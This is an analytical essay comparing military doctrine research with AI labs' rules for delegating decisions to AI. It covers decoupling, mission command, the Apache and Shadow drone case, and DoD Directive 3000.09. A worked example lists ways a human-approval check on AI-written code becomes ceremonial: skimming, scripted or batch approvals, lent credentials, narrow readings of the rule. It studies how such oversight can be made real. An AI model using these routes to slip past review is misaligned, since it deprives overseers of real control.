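# How organisations institutionalise rules for delegating decisions to AI

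## What delegation rules are and how to tell whether they are followed

Delegating a decision to artificial intelligence (AI) means letting a software system make, or help to make, a choice that a person in an organisation used to make. Armed forces do this when a program ranks possible targets or steers a missile in its last seconds of flight. AI labs, the companies that build the most capable models, do it when they let those models write software, run experiments or alter the computer systems the company depends on. Both have written delegation rules, which set out which decisions an AI system may take, under what conditions, and who approves, watches or stops it.

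Some of these rules shape daily work for years after the officials who drafted them have left. Others stay formally in force while staff ignore them, read them loosely or get a superior's permission to set them aside. Outsiders such as legislatures, customers and allied governments find it hard to tell which rules are followed, because they can usually see only the text. Scholars of military change and sociologists of organisations have studied this problem for decades, mostly without AI in mind.

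### Advice, approval and action within limits

In the most cautious arrangement, the AI only advises. Software suggests which intelligence reports an analyst should read first, or proposes a repair for a faulty program, and nothing happens until a person acts on the suggestion. Under an approval arrangement, the AI prepares an action and carries it out once a person consents. An AI agent, meaning a system that can take a series of steps with software tools, might write a change to a program, ask permission, and then install the change if permitted. Where the AI acts alone, people set limits beforehand, such as a geographical area, a class of target, a spending cap or a list of permitted commands, and the system chooses within them without asking again.

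*Evolving towards military innovation*, a 2023 article on AI in the Australian Army's command system, defines autonomy as a machine's ability to perform a task without human input. Defining autonomy by task is useful because the same drone may navigate alone and still need a person's consent to fire. The article also distinguishes "autonomy-in-motion" (robots and vehicles) from "autonomy-at-rest" (the planning, coordination and paperwork behind an operation). Autonomy-at-rest draws less public attention, but it covers much of what a headquarters could delegate to AI and nearly everything an AI lab could.

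Each arrangement requires something different from people. Action within limits depends on whoever sets the limits and on someone being able to stop the system. Approval depends on human review, the required check of an AI output or action by a person before it takes effect. Practice can shift from one arrangement to another without anyone amending a document. For example, if an officer accepts every recommendation from an advisory system without adequate checking, a tendency psychologists call automation bias, the system becomes nearly autonomous even though it is still advisory under the regulations.

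### Doctrine, directives, orders and company policies

Large organisations delegated decisions to people long before they delegated any to software, and they use the same legal mechanisms for both. In the United States, a federal statute, Title 10 of the United States Code, gives the secretary of defense and the secretary's subordinates their authority. In *Delegate to Innovate*, a study of weapons procurement, Clare (2026) explains that defence regulations then govern how that authority is passed down in routine circumstances. Clare finds that senior leaders persistently have too little time for any one project, while the subordinates who do have time lack the authority to decide. The same problem arises when a rule requires a person to approve what an AI system does, usually with many more decisions to review.

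Delegation rules appear in several kinds of document, some more binding than others. Doctrine, an armed force's official written account of how it fights and commands, is the least binding. It guides training and planning, but commanders may depart from it when circumstances call for it. Fay (2016), in *Exploring the Politics of Military Doctrine*, reports a list of its functions by the political scientist Barry Posen: doctrine signals readiness to allies and adversaries, shows civilian officials what resources the force needs, gives subordinates a common framework, and motivates them. The first two functions are aimed at people outside the force, so a doctrine could reassure an ally and support a budget request even if no unit changed its habits.

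A directive is a standing instruction from the head of a department to subordinate organisations, and it binds them until the issuer amends, waives or cancels it. A superior gives an order to specific subordinates, often for a specific operation, so orders are often the shortest-lived of the military documents. They are also the most binding, because a soldier who disobeys a lawful order commits an offence.

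Company policy gets its force from the employment contract and from management's power to withdraw access, reprimand or dismiss. AI labs have policies for internal deployment, which is a lab's use of its own model within the company, often before public release. Many also publish a frontier safety policy, which links measured model capabilities to required safeguards. Management can rewrite either document far more easily than a government can amend a statute. Unless a law or contract lets outsiders check or enforce the policy, the company judges its own compliance.

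A document's formal rank is a poor guide to its effect, partly because the people at the top of a hierarchy can often lawfully set a standing rule aside. Clare recommends that the secretary of defense do this by taking back authorities normally spread over many officials and giving them, for one project, to one named innovator. Enforcement may also happen outside formal documents. For example, a software permission that no policy document mentions can stop an engineer more reliably than a directive that nobody checks.

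### Institutionalised rules, paper rules and decoupling

An institutionalised rule shapes routine behaviour through training, budgets, careers, software settings and penalties, and stays in effect after the people who wrote it have left. A paper rule is formally in force but does not change what people do. Most rules fall between the two, and a rule can move from one to the other over time.

*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977), a theoretical article in sociology, gives the classic account of why paper rules are so common. Meyer and Rowan distinguish an organisation's formal structure, meaning its offices, programmes, goals and policies, from its day-to-day work. They propose that organisations adopt a formal structure partly because the surrounding society expects it, whereas earlier theory had assumed they adopt it because it coordinates the work. A firm with a safety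 department, a recognised accounting method and a personnel office looks responsible, whether or not any of these improves its product. It gains legitimacy and resources, and it has an answer to charges of negligence.

The general rules an organisation is expected to have fit particular cases badly (in one of the article's examples, a federal safety inspector's visit causes intolerable delay), and rules from different sources contradict one another. An organisation that enforced all of them closely would mainly create a public record of its own inconsistency, so managers inspect less and leave staff to sort things out informally. Meyer and Rowan call this separation of formal rules from daily work "decoupling".

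They list several signs of decoupling. Managers leave activities to professionals and stop checking them. Goals become vague, and organisations stop looking at data on results, as when hospitals avoid information about cure rates. Inspection becomes ceremonial. Colleagues value people who can get things done by breaking the rules. The arrangement lasts because of a "logic of confidence", in which insiders and outsiders assume good faith and politely overlook anomalies. None of this requires anyone to lie. Decoupled organisations run in an orderly way, and many of their members sincerely believe in the formal structure.

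Meyer and Rowan use "institutionalized rules" to mean rules that society takes for granted as proper, and they distinguish these sharply from actual behaviour. A rule can be institutionalised in their sense and still be a paper rule inside every organisation that adopts it. They also observe that organisations in one industry tend to share formal structures while their practices vary widely. If that holds for AI, an outsider can learn little about how any one lab works from the fact that several have published similar policies.

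The article illustrates the theory's propositions, largely with examples from schools and hospitals, but does not test them. Paper rules can also have causes other than the wish for legitimacy. *Putting Innovation into Practice* (Lewis, Knoll and colleagues, 2020) describes how the US Marine Corps hardly acted for decades on its mission to defend forward naval bases. Congress gave the Corps that mission in 1894, and in 1900 the secretary of the navy ordered it to form a unit for the purpose. The Marines created a battalion and held a landing exercise in 1901, but their doctrine, organisation and priorities otherwise stayed the same. In 1909 the Navy's General Board tried to make base defence the Corps's main mission, and in 1914 it asked for coursework and yearly exercises. The Corps, busy in places such as Mexico and Haiti, did not comply. Annual landing exercises began only in 1935, forty-one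 years after Congress had acted, and by then the Corps had reorganised its forces and refocused its schools on landings. More urgent work is enough to explain the delay, without any wish to impress outsiders. The case also shows that a single visible sign can mislead, since an observer who counted battalions in 1901 would have concluded that the Corps had fully adopted the mission.

### A worked example: approving code written by AI

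Suppose a software company adopts a rule that no AI agent may put code into production (the live system that customers use) without a person's approval. The company and its numbers are invented. The rule falls under the approval arrangement, since the agent writes the change and installs it after a person approves.

The rule can work only if reviewers have enough time to follow it. Suppose agents propose 600 changes a day and a careful review takes ten minutes. The company then needs 100 hours of review a day. If it has ten reviewers with two hours each, it has 20 hours, or two minutes per change. It can hire more reviewers, slow the agents down, or openly amend the rule to exempt trivial changes. If it does none of these, the reviewers will skim. The log will still show 600 approvals, and the company could truthfully report full compliance to its board.

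An observer with access to the company would therefore want to look well beyond the log.

| Where to look | If the rule is institutionalised | If it is a paper rule |
|---|---|---|
| Software settings | The release system blocks any agent's change that lacks approval from a named person | Agents hold credentials that let them install changes directly, and the rule exists only in a handbook |
| Reviewers' time | Managers set hours aside for review and reduce other work to match | Reviewers fit approvals in between other tasks, and their targets count only finished features |
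| Refusals | Records contain rejected and amended changes, with reasons | Almost everything passes, much of it within seconds, or nobody keeps records |
| Breaches | A bypass leads to an inquiry and has consequences for whoever arranged it | Colleagues shrug, or thank the engineer who got the release out on time |
| Emergencies | A written exception covers them, expires by itself, and someone examines each use | "Temporary" exemptions accumulate |
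| Staff changes | New employees learn the procedure in training, and it survives the departure of the manager who introduced it | The practice fades when its sponsor leaves |

No single row is enough to show whether a rule is followed. A month without refusals may mean that the reviewers aren't checking the code or that the agents write good code. An observer could find out which by slipping in some changes with known faults and counting how many are approved. Blocking software guarantees only that a click took place, though it looks like the firmest evidence. An engineer can write a script that clicks, approve changes in batches of fifty, or lend an agent a personal password. In each case the company has moved from requiring approval to letting the AI act alone, without setting the limits that such an arrangement needs.

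People can also weaken the rule by interpreting it narrowly. They may decide that a change to a configuration file isn't "code", that a system serving only employees isn't "production", or that one approval in the morning covers everything an agent does until evening. Each interpretation may be reasonable by itself, but together they can leave the rule applying to almost nothing, even though its wording in the handbook hasn't changed.

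The hardest case to classify is the sincere ritual, in which every reviewer opens every change, glances at it and approves it. The rule has changed behaviour, so in the narrowest sense it is more than a rule on paper, but inspection has become the kind of ceremony that Meyer and Rowan describe. A workable test is whether the approval can alter the outcome. That depends on whether reviewers have the time and knowledge to find a fault, and whether management would back a junior reviewer who rejects a change on the day of a release. It helps if one identifiable person answers for each approval. Clare makes the corresponding point about procurement, where spreading authority over many offices makes each official less accountable for the result.

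### Military innovation studies

Scholars in military innovation studies have looked longest at whether armed forces really change. The field began with Posen's 1984 book on the armies and air forces of Britain, France and Germany between the world wars. Adam Grissom's 2006 review still organises the research. His working definition of innovation, based on the cases scholars had chosen to study, was a change in how units in the field operate that makes them markedly more effective. New manuals and organisation charts do not qualify by themselves. Earlier, in a passage that Lewis and colleagues quote, the political scientist Stephen Rosen had likewise excluded changes in formal doctrine that "leave the essential workings of that organization unaltered".

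The first half of Grissom's definition is the more useful one for delegation rules because it directs attention to conduct. The second half, which concerns effectiveness, is harder to apply. Lewis and colleagues note that the field tends to count a change as an innovation only if it led to better results in battle, and they soften their own definition to changes "potentially" resulting in greater effectiveness. But a delegation rule may not aim at greater fighting power. Often its purpose is restraint, and it succeeds when a strike or a software release does not happen. Theories developed to explain why navies adopted the aircraft carrier may therefore need some adjustment to explain why an organisation keeps to a limit.

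Grissom sorted the explanations of innovation into four schools, which Griffin (2017), in *Military Innovation Studies*, summarises with their main authors:

- **Civil-military relations.** Change comes from dealings between civilian leaders and the armed forces, and in Posen's version from civilians who work with unconventional insiders, or mavericks.
- **Rivalry between services.** Armies, navies and air forces compete for missions and money, and the competition influences which innovations appear. Andrew Bacevich's study of the US Army in the early nuclear age is the usual reference.
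- **Rivalry within a service.** Branches of one service, such as the aviators and the battleship officers of a navy, contend over how to win the next war. Rosen's work, which stresses senior sponsorship and promotion, belongs here.
- **Culture.** Shared beliefs about what the organisation is for govern which changes its members will accept. Theo Farrell and Terry Terriff trace cultural change to senior leaders, to external shocks and to imitation of other armed forces.

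The boundaries between the schools are loose. Haelig, in *Contemporary American Military Innovation*, presents Rosen's theory as bottom-up, whereas Grissom complained that all four schools looked mainly from the top down and neglected what units in the field devise for themselves. Research on such adaptation has grown quickly since then, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Griffin reports Sergio Catignani's finding that when British soldiers improvise well at the lower levels, the army may be under less pressure to learn. Good practice without a rule is the opposite of a rule that exists only on paper, and it tends to be lost when the people who invented it leave.

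*Evolving towards military innovation* disputes a premise shared by much of this literature, that armies resist change until something breaks the resistance. The paper treats institutions as both formal rules and informal norms, and argues that officers can reach a consensus through years of discussion. Interviews with 17 serving Australian officers and one defence civil servant showed that their attitudes to AI in command grew out of shared experience with earlier digital systems. The sample is small, and the interviews covered opinions about future technology, not observed conduct, but the finding suggests that a delegation rule is easier to introduce where it resembles something people already do. Many software engineers, for example, were reviewing one another's code before AI wrote any of it.

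### How far armies and AI labs can be compared

Armies and AI labs are both hierarchies in which leaders depend on specialists whose work they cannot closely check. Both hand decisions to systems whose failures could be grave, and both write rules partly to direct their own staff and partly to reassure outsiders. Management ideas have also long passed between military and civilian organisations. In *Organising Military Innovation*, Stott, Pendlebury and Tracey (2025) point out that organisation theory drew many of its models and metaphors from the military, and that the Australian Defence Force now publishes a corporate plan with performance measures. They complain that organisation scholars mostly ignore armies, and want them to work with scholars of military innovation. They argue that the comparison is worth making, but do not show that findings about one kind of organisation apply to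 the other.

Differences in size and age are the most obvious limits on the comparison. The US Department of Defense has millions of people and services that date from the eighteenth century, while the leading labs have thousands of employees and mostly took shape after 2010. Few rules in a young company have had time to outlast the people who wrote them, so it is hard to check for this mark of an institutionalised rule. A lab's smaller size lets it add a check to all its engineers' tools within weeks, but also lets its chief executive remove the check just as quickly.

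Legal authority differs too. Soldiers serve under military law and cannot simply resign over an order they dislike, whereas an engineer can leave for a competitor. Armed forces also promote their senior leaders from within, so control over promotion helps enforce a military rule more than it would a rule in a company that can hire managers from outside.

Competition affects labs and armies differently. Greco (2025), in *Tactical Innovation in the Military*, writes that customers, revenue and profit give private firms a strong and continuous signal, while a peacetime army has only weak equivalents, because a unit's budget does not depend on any measured value it delivers and the unit has every reason to spend all of it. This suggests that labs should adapt faster, but the market signal concerns products, and customers who notice a late release rarely notice a skipped review. Meyer and Rowan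 expected rules and work to stay closely aligned where outsiders can easily judge the output, and to diverge where they cannot. A lab may well keep tight control over what it ships and loose control over the precautions it takes beforehand.

Rules also differ in how often events test them. Scholars treat combat as what Stott and colleagues call the final audit of a military innovation, and most armies face it rarely. Haelig argues that even sixteen years of fighting insurgents did not really test the weapons and methods the United States was developing for war against a major power. By contrast, a rule about approving code applies hundreds of times a day, so a lab that checks can learn within a week whether people follow it. But a lab may go years before it first needs its procedure for shutting down a model that has begun to act dangerously. Until then, like a peacetime army, it can judge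 the procedure only by exercises.

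## Why written military doctrine often leaves practice unchanged

An army that wants its soldiers to act differently usually begins by writing a new manual. In late 2006 the US Army and Marine Corps wrote one for counterinsurgency, the fight against irregular forces that hide among civilians and draw support from them. The manual, by Lieutenant Generals David Petraeus and James Amos, gave soldiers duties far outside ordinary combat, which World Politics Review's *Counterinsurgency* lists as protecting the local population, improving democratic government, fighting corruption, delivering economic projects and establishing the rule of law. Many commentators thought the manual showed that the American military had at last understood what was going wrong in Iraq and Afghanistan.

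In RAND's *Doctrine of Eternal Recurrence* (2008), the political scientist Austin Long tested the assumption that units fight roughly as their manuals describe, and concluded that it was false.

### Counterinsurgency on paper and in the field

Long compared American doctrine with American operations in two periods, 1960 to 1970 and 2003 to 2006. He reports that under the doctrine of the 1960s, units were to win over the population, improve relations between soldiers and civilians, operate in small groups and gather intelligence, but most commanders in Vietnam tried to defeat the insurgents with large operations and overwhelming firepower. Long found a similar preference for high-intensity warfare in Afghanistan and Iraq four decades later. He concluded that ingrained concepts and beliefs influence operations much more than written doctrine does, and that changing those beliefs would require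 the military to reorient its thinking.

The second period Long studied ends in the year the new manual came out, so he could not observe whether it changed anything. His doubts about it were a forecast based mainly on the 1960s, when the Army already had sensible written advice that most units did not follow.

Differences among American units in Iraq support Long's finding better than the contrast between the decades does. In a passage reproduced in Small Wars Journal's *Doctrine of Eternal Recurrence* (2008), Long observes that Army Special Forces had always considered helping foreign governments fight insurgents part of their core mission, and that their thinking was often at odds with the larger Army's. The Marines fell somewhere in between. All three fought the same war at the same time, so national doctrine cannot explain why they fought it differently.

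A Special Forces reader objected in the journal that a statute makes this mission a core one for special operations forces, while doctrine requires every service to provide trained forces for it. The point about doctrine supports Long, since the regular Army also had the duty in writing and did not adopt the mission as its own. But the statute suggests a competing explanation, because a mission set by law tends to bring money, selection and training. Special Forces soldiers may think as they do because the law organised their working lives around the task.

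### How far two periods of one army's record can go

Long's two periods are a small sample, and they are not independent. Conrad Crane, who studied the Army's response to defeat in Vietnam, argues that Americans tried to forget counterinsurgency by refocusing on conventional war. The officers who commanded in Iraq in 2003 had made their careers in the army that this reaction produced. The second period is therefore partly a consequence of the first, and the two look more like one long case than two separate tests.

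In the second period, soldiers may have lacked doctrine rather than ignored it. Simmons (2010), in *U.S. Counterinsurgency Doctrine (1980-2003)*, argues that the Army developed so little counterinsurgency doctrine in those years that regular units had no basis for such operations after the invasion of Iraq. If he is right, a better manual might have helped. But Simmons attributes the gap to Army thinking in the 1980s, which Colonel Harry Summers's book *On Strategy* both reflected and influenced. Summers blamed the defeat in Vietnam on civilian leaders and flawed strategy, and held that the Army had spent too much effort on the insurgents. Officers' beliefs thus affected both which manuals the Army wrote and how it fought. A modified version of Long's argument therefore still holds, because changing the text leaves those beliefs in place.

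Historians disagree about how the US Army needed to fight the enemy it faced in Vietnam in the 1960s. David Fitzgerald's *Learning to Forget* describes a school of critics, including Andrew Krepinevich and John Nagl, who hold that the Army did not understand counterinsurgency. They point to the Marines' Combined Action Program, which used joint American and Vietnamese platoons to protect hamlets over the long term. General William Westmoreland, the American commander, opposed the program. But he also faced regular North Vietnamese regiments, which a platoon in a hamlet could not have stopped. Some of the large operations that departed from the manual may have been a reasonable response to that threat.

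Long later tested the idea more widely in his doctoral thesis, *First War Syndrome* (2010), which compared the US Army, the US Marine Corps and the British Army in South Vietnam, Kenya and Iraq, and looked more briefly at Afghanistan and Pakistan. He weighed four possible explanations of doctrine: armies respond rationally to their circumstances, civilians force changes on them, all armies pursue the same organisational interests (such as resources, prestige and autonomy), or each army's culture filters what it learns. Long traces a culture to a formative "first war", whose lessons military schools pass on to officers who never saw it. For the US Army this was the Civil War. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Considering the Soul of Armies* (2017), which summarises Long's later book, the Army then trained officers to lead large conscript forces with abundant industrial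 firepower.

The thesis reaches a more careful conclusion than the 2008 study. Culture strongly influenced doctrine and operations when battlefield information was ambiguous, as it often is in counterinsurgency, but had much less influence when the information was clear. In Long's account, culture is useful because it helps an organisation make sense of confusing evidence, but it sometimes filters out evidence that matters.

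So the two periods, together with the thesis, support the claim that a new text changes little where people cannot easily tell whether their old way of working has failed, but not the broader claim that beliefs always affect practice more than manuals do. Some delegation rules apply to work of this kind. An officer who wrongly approves an AI system's choice of target may not learn of the error for months, if ever, whereas an engineer who lets an AI agent take down the company's website finds out the same day.

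### Mission command and Shamir's two gaps

Mission command is the closest military precedent for rules on delegating to AI because it concerns who decides, whereas counterinsurgency doctrine concerns how soldiers fight. A superior states the aim and the reasons for it (the "commander's intent"), and subordinates choose how to achieve it, changing the plan without asking when it no longer fits the situation. In *Transforming Command*, Eitan Shamir (2011) calls this a contract in which the commander gives up control over the method and relies on the subordinate to act wisely without supervision.

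Shamir traces *Auftragstaktik* from the Prussian army to the American, British and Israeli armies. The Prussians developed the idea after Napoleon defeated them at Jena in 1806, and Helmuth von Moltke, who led their general staff later in the century, institutionalised it. Their officers practised it even while the term was absent from their official manuals. The three later armies took the already developed idea from Prussian history, wrote it into their manuals, and then tried to make it a habit.

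Shamir divides that process into adoption, adaptation and praxis. Adoption is the decision to take up a foreign concept. American and British officers did so in the second half of the Cold War, when they wanted to offset the Red Army's numbers and looked to the fighting qualities of the German army of the Second World War. The Australian brigadier Chris Field points out in *Review Essay* that each of the three armies had also suffered a shock: defeat in Vietnam for the Americans, a hard-fought victory in the Falklands for the British, and a declining performance in 1973 and then in Lebanon for the Israelis.

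Shamir places the interpretation gap in adaptation, when an army works the concept into its official doctrine. The officers who write the doctrine interpret German practice through their own army's culture, so the text differs from German practice before any unit has tried it. In 2012, for example, the US Army replaced "command and control" with "mission command", which then meant both a philosophy of decentralisation and the ordinary work of directing forces. The Army Leader's *Adopting Mission Command* reports that the change caused confusion and that the Army has since reversed it.

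The praxis gap is the difference between the adapted doctrine as written and what units do in combat. Some of its causes lie outside the army, such as a change in the kind of war it has to fight or in its relations with civilian leaders. Others lie in the army's own education, training and personnel policies. A concept can change when it is adapted into doctrine and again when units apply it, so the resulting practice may not have the effect for which the adopters chose the concept.

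Distinguishing the two gaps helps reformers choose a remedy. A clearer manual can narrow the interpretation gap but does almost nothing to close the praxis gap. According to Field, Shamir proposes closing the praxis gap through education, training and personnel policy, technology that assists commanders without being treated as a cure-all, and a clear understanding with civilian leaders.

The framework is better at describing than at predicting. It counts any difference between German practice and a modern army's conduct as a gap, so almost no outcome could refute it, and it doesn't predict how wide a gap will be. Field also complains that Shamir's account of the three armies trails off in the 1990s and that he tests mission command against recent wars too quickly, in 25 pages.

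### The American army's habit of central control

Shamir argues that the US Army's difficulties began long before it discovered *Auftragstaktik*, because it had learned command from business. He means the quantitative school of management that runs from Frederick Taylor and Henry Ford to operations research and systems analysis. Managers in that tradition work out the best method centrally and measure whether subordinates keep to it. Mission command fundamentally conflicts with this approach because it leaves the method to the subordinate. The Army wrote mission command into its manuals but used it less successfully in operations, and Shamir attributes the difference to the managerial legacy.

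Later relapses fit his account. *U.S. Army Mission Command at a Crossroads*, by Army officer Ryan Orsini in The Strategy Bridge, describes several. In Iraq and Afghanistan, the Army dispersed its units and decentralised their structure on paper, but headquarters with unprecedented access to information kept control in practice. The Army also centralised training when money was short in the 1990s and 2010s, imposing compulsory schedules on units about to deploy. In his foreword to Shamir's book, quoted in a review by Hoffman (2011), Brigadier General H. R. McMaster thought that even before the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, American planners had come to treat war as "mainly a targeting exercise" and had begun to lose sight of mission command. This evidence suggests that when superiors have better sensors and networks, they are tempted to take back decisions that doctrine gives to their subordinates.

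Orsini adds another gap, which he calls trust. Within a unit, trust grows or shrinks daily as leaders and teams deal with one another. Soldiers also need confidence that the institution will let a unit act on its own initiative, and they lose it when the chief of staff condemns micromanagement but detailed instructions keep arriving. A new manual can make this worse, because each unkept promise makes soldiers less likely to believe the next.

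Army officers have made similar complaints. Doug Orsi and Bobby Mundell, two retired colonels who support the Army War College's Center for Strategic Leadership, analysed 52 student research projects on mission command and reported on them in War Room, the college's online journal. The obstacles that the students identified included overly bureaucratic processes at the home base. Soldiers fill in a risk-planning worksheet before they travel on leave, for example. A commander whose units are spread over kilometres finds it hard to supervise everything and has to delegate. At home, the same commander has everyone within reach, and a subordinate's mistake may damage the commander's own career.

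Orsi and Mundell write that when something goes wrong, the Army's instinct is to exert control, write a checklist and require the whole chain of command to approve similar matters in future. Those approvals limit initiative, so junior leaders get less practice in making decisions. They also cite focus groups in which battalion and brigade commanders and senior sergeants doubted whether mid-grade leaders had enough experience to run training at home. Commanders who respond to that doubt by tightening control will keep those leaders inexperienced.

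The 52 projects are weak evidence of what officers actually do, because they record what a self-selected group chose to write about. Orsi and Mundell do not say how many officers made each point or count any actual decisions. The projects are better evidence of what experienced officers believe is blocking the doctrine, and a better-worded manual could remove few of those obstacles.

### The case for more control

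Not everyone regrets the gap between doctrine and practice. Lamb (2020), in *The Micromanagement Myth and Mission Command*, examined civilian oversight of American military operations since the Second World War and found that too little oversight did far more damage to strategic results than too much. He argues that commentators got some episodes backwards, including the intervention in Somalia, which they treated as a warning against meddling when the problem was a lack of oversight.

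Lamb also criticises relations within the armed forces. Senior officers in Iraq and Afghanistan seem to have been so wary of micromanaging that they did not impose successful tactics on their brigade commanders. Lamb cites the Army's study of brigades in Iraq, which concluded that this left the Army unable to spread methods that were plainly working. He thinks a superior should step in only when a wider view of the operation reveals a danger that the subordinate cannot see. He considers it harmful micromanagement when superiors intervene because they once did the subordinate's job and would have done it differently.

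*Beyond Auftragstaktik* (Lythgoe, 2020) argues that many American officers have misread the German example as a call to push every decision as far down as possible, an interpretation gap in Shamir's sense. Admirers of the initiative shown at Sedan in May 1940 overlook the planning that preceded it and the rescue that followed. General Heinz Guderian's corps planned and rehearsed its crossing of the Meuse in detail. Once across, one of his division commanders pressed on without orders, in line with Guderian's known intent, and ended up in a narrow salient with no tanks. Guderian's staff rushed armour over the river just in time to beat off the French counter-attack.

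Lythgoe's other example is Israel. In 1956 Israeli brigades fought almost independently, with little more than a mission and a statement of intent. Some did well, but they failed to support one another and often fired on their own side. After the war Israeli commanders decided they had given the brigades too much independence, and in 1967 division and corps commanders coordinated them, with great success. Even then, control varied. One division commander in the Sinai improvised his way along the coast while another ran a tightly controlled assault on a fortified position. The comparison suggests that closer coordination helped, but Israel also destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the first morning of the 1967 war, which was not a result of command style.

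Lythgoe agrees with the reformers that US Army commanders overcontrol because they distrust subordinates, dislike risk or cannot bear uncertainty. He cites research in which officers selected for the War College scored lower than the general population on openness to experience, and those selected for brigade command scored lower still. To correct this, he proposes a repeating cycle in which the commander coordinates, explains the intent, lets subordinates act, and uses their reports to decide how much control the next stage needs.

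A departure from doctrine can therefore be good judgement. A commander who tightens control for a complicated assault and loosens it afterwards is using mission command sensibly, while one who keeps every decision because an inspection is due is not. The manual hardly helps an observer tell these cases apart, because the 2019 definition, as Orsi and Mundell quote it, describes decentralised execution "appropriate to the situation", and almost any commander can claim to comply with that. An observer would learn more by asking for the operational reason behind a restriction and checking whether the restriction ended when the reason did.

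### Apache helicopters and Shadow drones

Units can also meet every formal requirement of a programme and gain nothing from it. The fullest account of such a case is in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a wider study of military AI adoption. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, served in one of the squadrons concerned.

During a deployment to Iraq in 2006, the 25th Combat Aviation Brigade paired drones from Task Force ODIN with Apache attack helicopters from the 82nd Airborne Division. The drones could watch an area continuously and relay radio messages beyond line of sight, which neither helicopters nor ground troops could do. The task force chose its mix of aircraft to suit each mission and kept upgrading the hardware and software. Colonel A. T. Ball, who commanded the brigade, said mission success rose from 80 per cent when the aircraft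 operated alone to as much as 95 per cent when they worked together. These figures are Ball's own estimate, with no stated definition of success or number of missions. An experimental unit with keen crews would probably have done better than average anyway, but the results still gave the Army good reason to continue.

In 2014 the Army began putting Apaches and RQ-7 Shadow drones under one command. By then its motive had changed, because it was retiring the Vietnam-era OH-58 scout helicopter and wanted a replacement. The Shadow was familiar, and its manufacturer, Textron, had designed it to work with the Apache and to let a helicopter pilot take control of it. The drone's role was to scout and mark targets for the pilots while they stayed under cover. An officer in the first squadron to deploy this way said he wanted Shadow operators to acquire a "gun pilot mentality", but Steckler complains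 that nobody proposed changing how the gun pilots themselves thought.

The Shadow drone and the Apache helicopter worked poorly together. The Shadow needed a long launch sequence and could not fly in weather that the Apache could handle, so it failed to keep up with crews who had to take off quickly. The Apache's cockpit integrated the drone's controls poorly, and already overloaded pilots had to divert attention from their own sensors to technical problems. A former Shadow operator told Steckler that infantry units had valued the drone for surveillance, but aviation units saw it as "just a liability".

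Units began to leave their Shadows at home when they went to war. One company commander explained that his unit had more reliable and more lethal surveillance aircraft available in the country. The programme still looked successful to senior leaders. In 2021 the Army named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion, partly because it had persisted in pairing helicopters with drones. The Army was still publishing papers on the effectiveness of the Apache and Shadow team in 2024, months after announcing that it would end the programme, which it did in 2025. Steckler estimated that the effort had taken millions of working hours and hundreds of millions of dollars.

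Anyone who counted drones, training hours or awards would have judged the change a success, much as the Marine Corps' new battalion would have misled an observer in 1901. Unlike a rule that exists only on paper, the programme changed crews' routine at home a good deal, and they trained with the Shadow and maintained it for years. But it did not change how they fought. Steckler blames a culture that rewards persistence and good news, and a lack of channels for junior leaders to report that the pairing did not work. The result resembles Meyer and Rowan's "logic of confidence".

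His account comes from one participant with strong views about the future of drones, and it does not separate culture from other possible causes. A drone that cannot fly in the wind would have disappointed an open-minded army too. The commanders who left it behind were probably right. The Army's failure was that the people writing the papers and giving out the prizes did not learn of this decision, though commanders repeated it across several deployments. Headquarters would have found the problem years earlier if it had compared the equipment each squadron owned with what the squadron took to war.

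### What does not carry over from soldiers to machines

Mission command, where it works, depends on years of shared experience between people. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) want armies to direct autonomous systems in a similar way, by giving them a commander's intent and limits and letting them act. They list the principles that Western armies attach to mission command, with ratings from Bunker's 2020 analysis of whether each applies to machines.

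| Principle | What it involves between people | Does it apply to machines? |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | Confidence in both directions, built on competence and shared experience | No |
| Shared understanding | A common picture of the problem, the purpose and the risks | In part |
| Commander's intent | A short statement of purpose, method and end state | In part |
| Mission orders | Instructions on what to achieve, without how | In part |
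| Disciplined initiative | A duty to act independently within the intent | In part |
| Risk acceptance | Willingness to act despite known risks | Yes |
| Competence | Ability to do the assigned task | Yes |

Bunker made these ratings before current language models could turn a written aim into a long series of steps, so the entries for intent and orders probably understate what newer systems can do. The "yes" for risk acceptance seems too generous. Hepworth and colleagues reason correctly that a machine can quantify a risk and choose a course of action, but an officer who accepts a risk also stands to lose soldiers, a career or his life if it turns out badly. That prospect, which a machine doesn't face, is part of what makes a superior willing to rely on the officer's judgement.

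Better models will not easily change the rating for mutual trust. Hepworth and colleagues write that a commander may develop confidence in a machine's behaviour, but the machine does not reciprocate. This matters because, according to the Army's 2019 manual, subordinates show more initiative when they believe their commander will support the outcome of their decisions, and a soldier with that belief is also more likely to admit a mistake early. The commander's confidence in a machine has to rest on testing, records of past performance and continued monitoring. Too much confidence leads to automation bias, while operators with too little leave the system's abilities unused and add to their own workload.

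Some of the obstacles that kept earlier doctrines from changing practice do not apply to machines. A machine has no habits from its first war, and engineers can apply a new limit to every copy of a program at once, whereas an army has to persuade thousands of officers. But the officers who set the limit and read the machine's reports keep all their old habits, including adding another approval after every accident.

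Shared training is harder to replace. Officers who have attended the same schools and exercises can guess what a colleague will do with a two-line order, so two lines can be enough. Lythgoe warns that even among people such understanding decays quickly in combat unless commanders refresh it. A unit usually has no part in training the AI system it works with, which a company has trained on data the unit has never seen. A software update can also change behaviour that the unit has spent months learning to expect. A defence official told Steckler that a US warship captain put off installing an AI-based update during the fighting with Yemen's Houthis in 2024 because of uncertainty about using the system in combat. Joint exercises would have helped the captain's crew learn how the system behaves, but the system would have learned nothing about the crew unless its developers had arranged for that.

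## The Pentagon's rules for autonomous weapons and AI-written software

The US military's main rule for delegating decisions to weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. It binds the services, unlike the manuals on counterinsurgency and mission command, and it names the officials who must approve certain weapons before they can go ahead. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Kathleen Hicks, a later deputy secretary, approved the latest public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

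### How the directive classifies weapons

The classification depends on who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It still counts as autonomous if an operator is watching and can stop it, but it is then called "operator-supervised". A semi-autonomous weapon system "is intended to only engage" targets that an operator has selected, either individually or as a specific group. It may find, identify, track and rank potential targets, time the shot and steer itself to impact, provided the operator decides what to attack.

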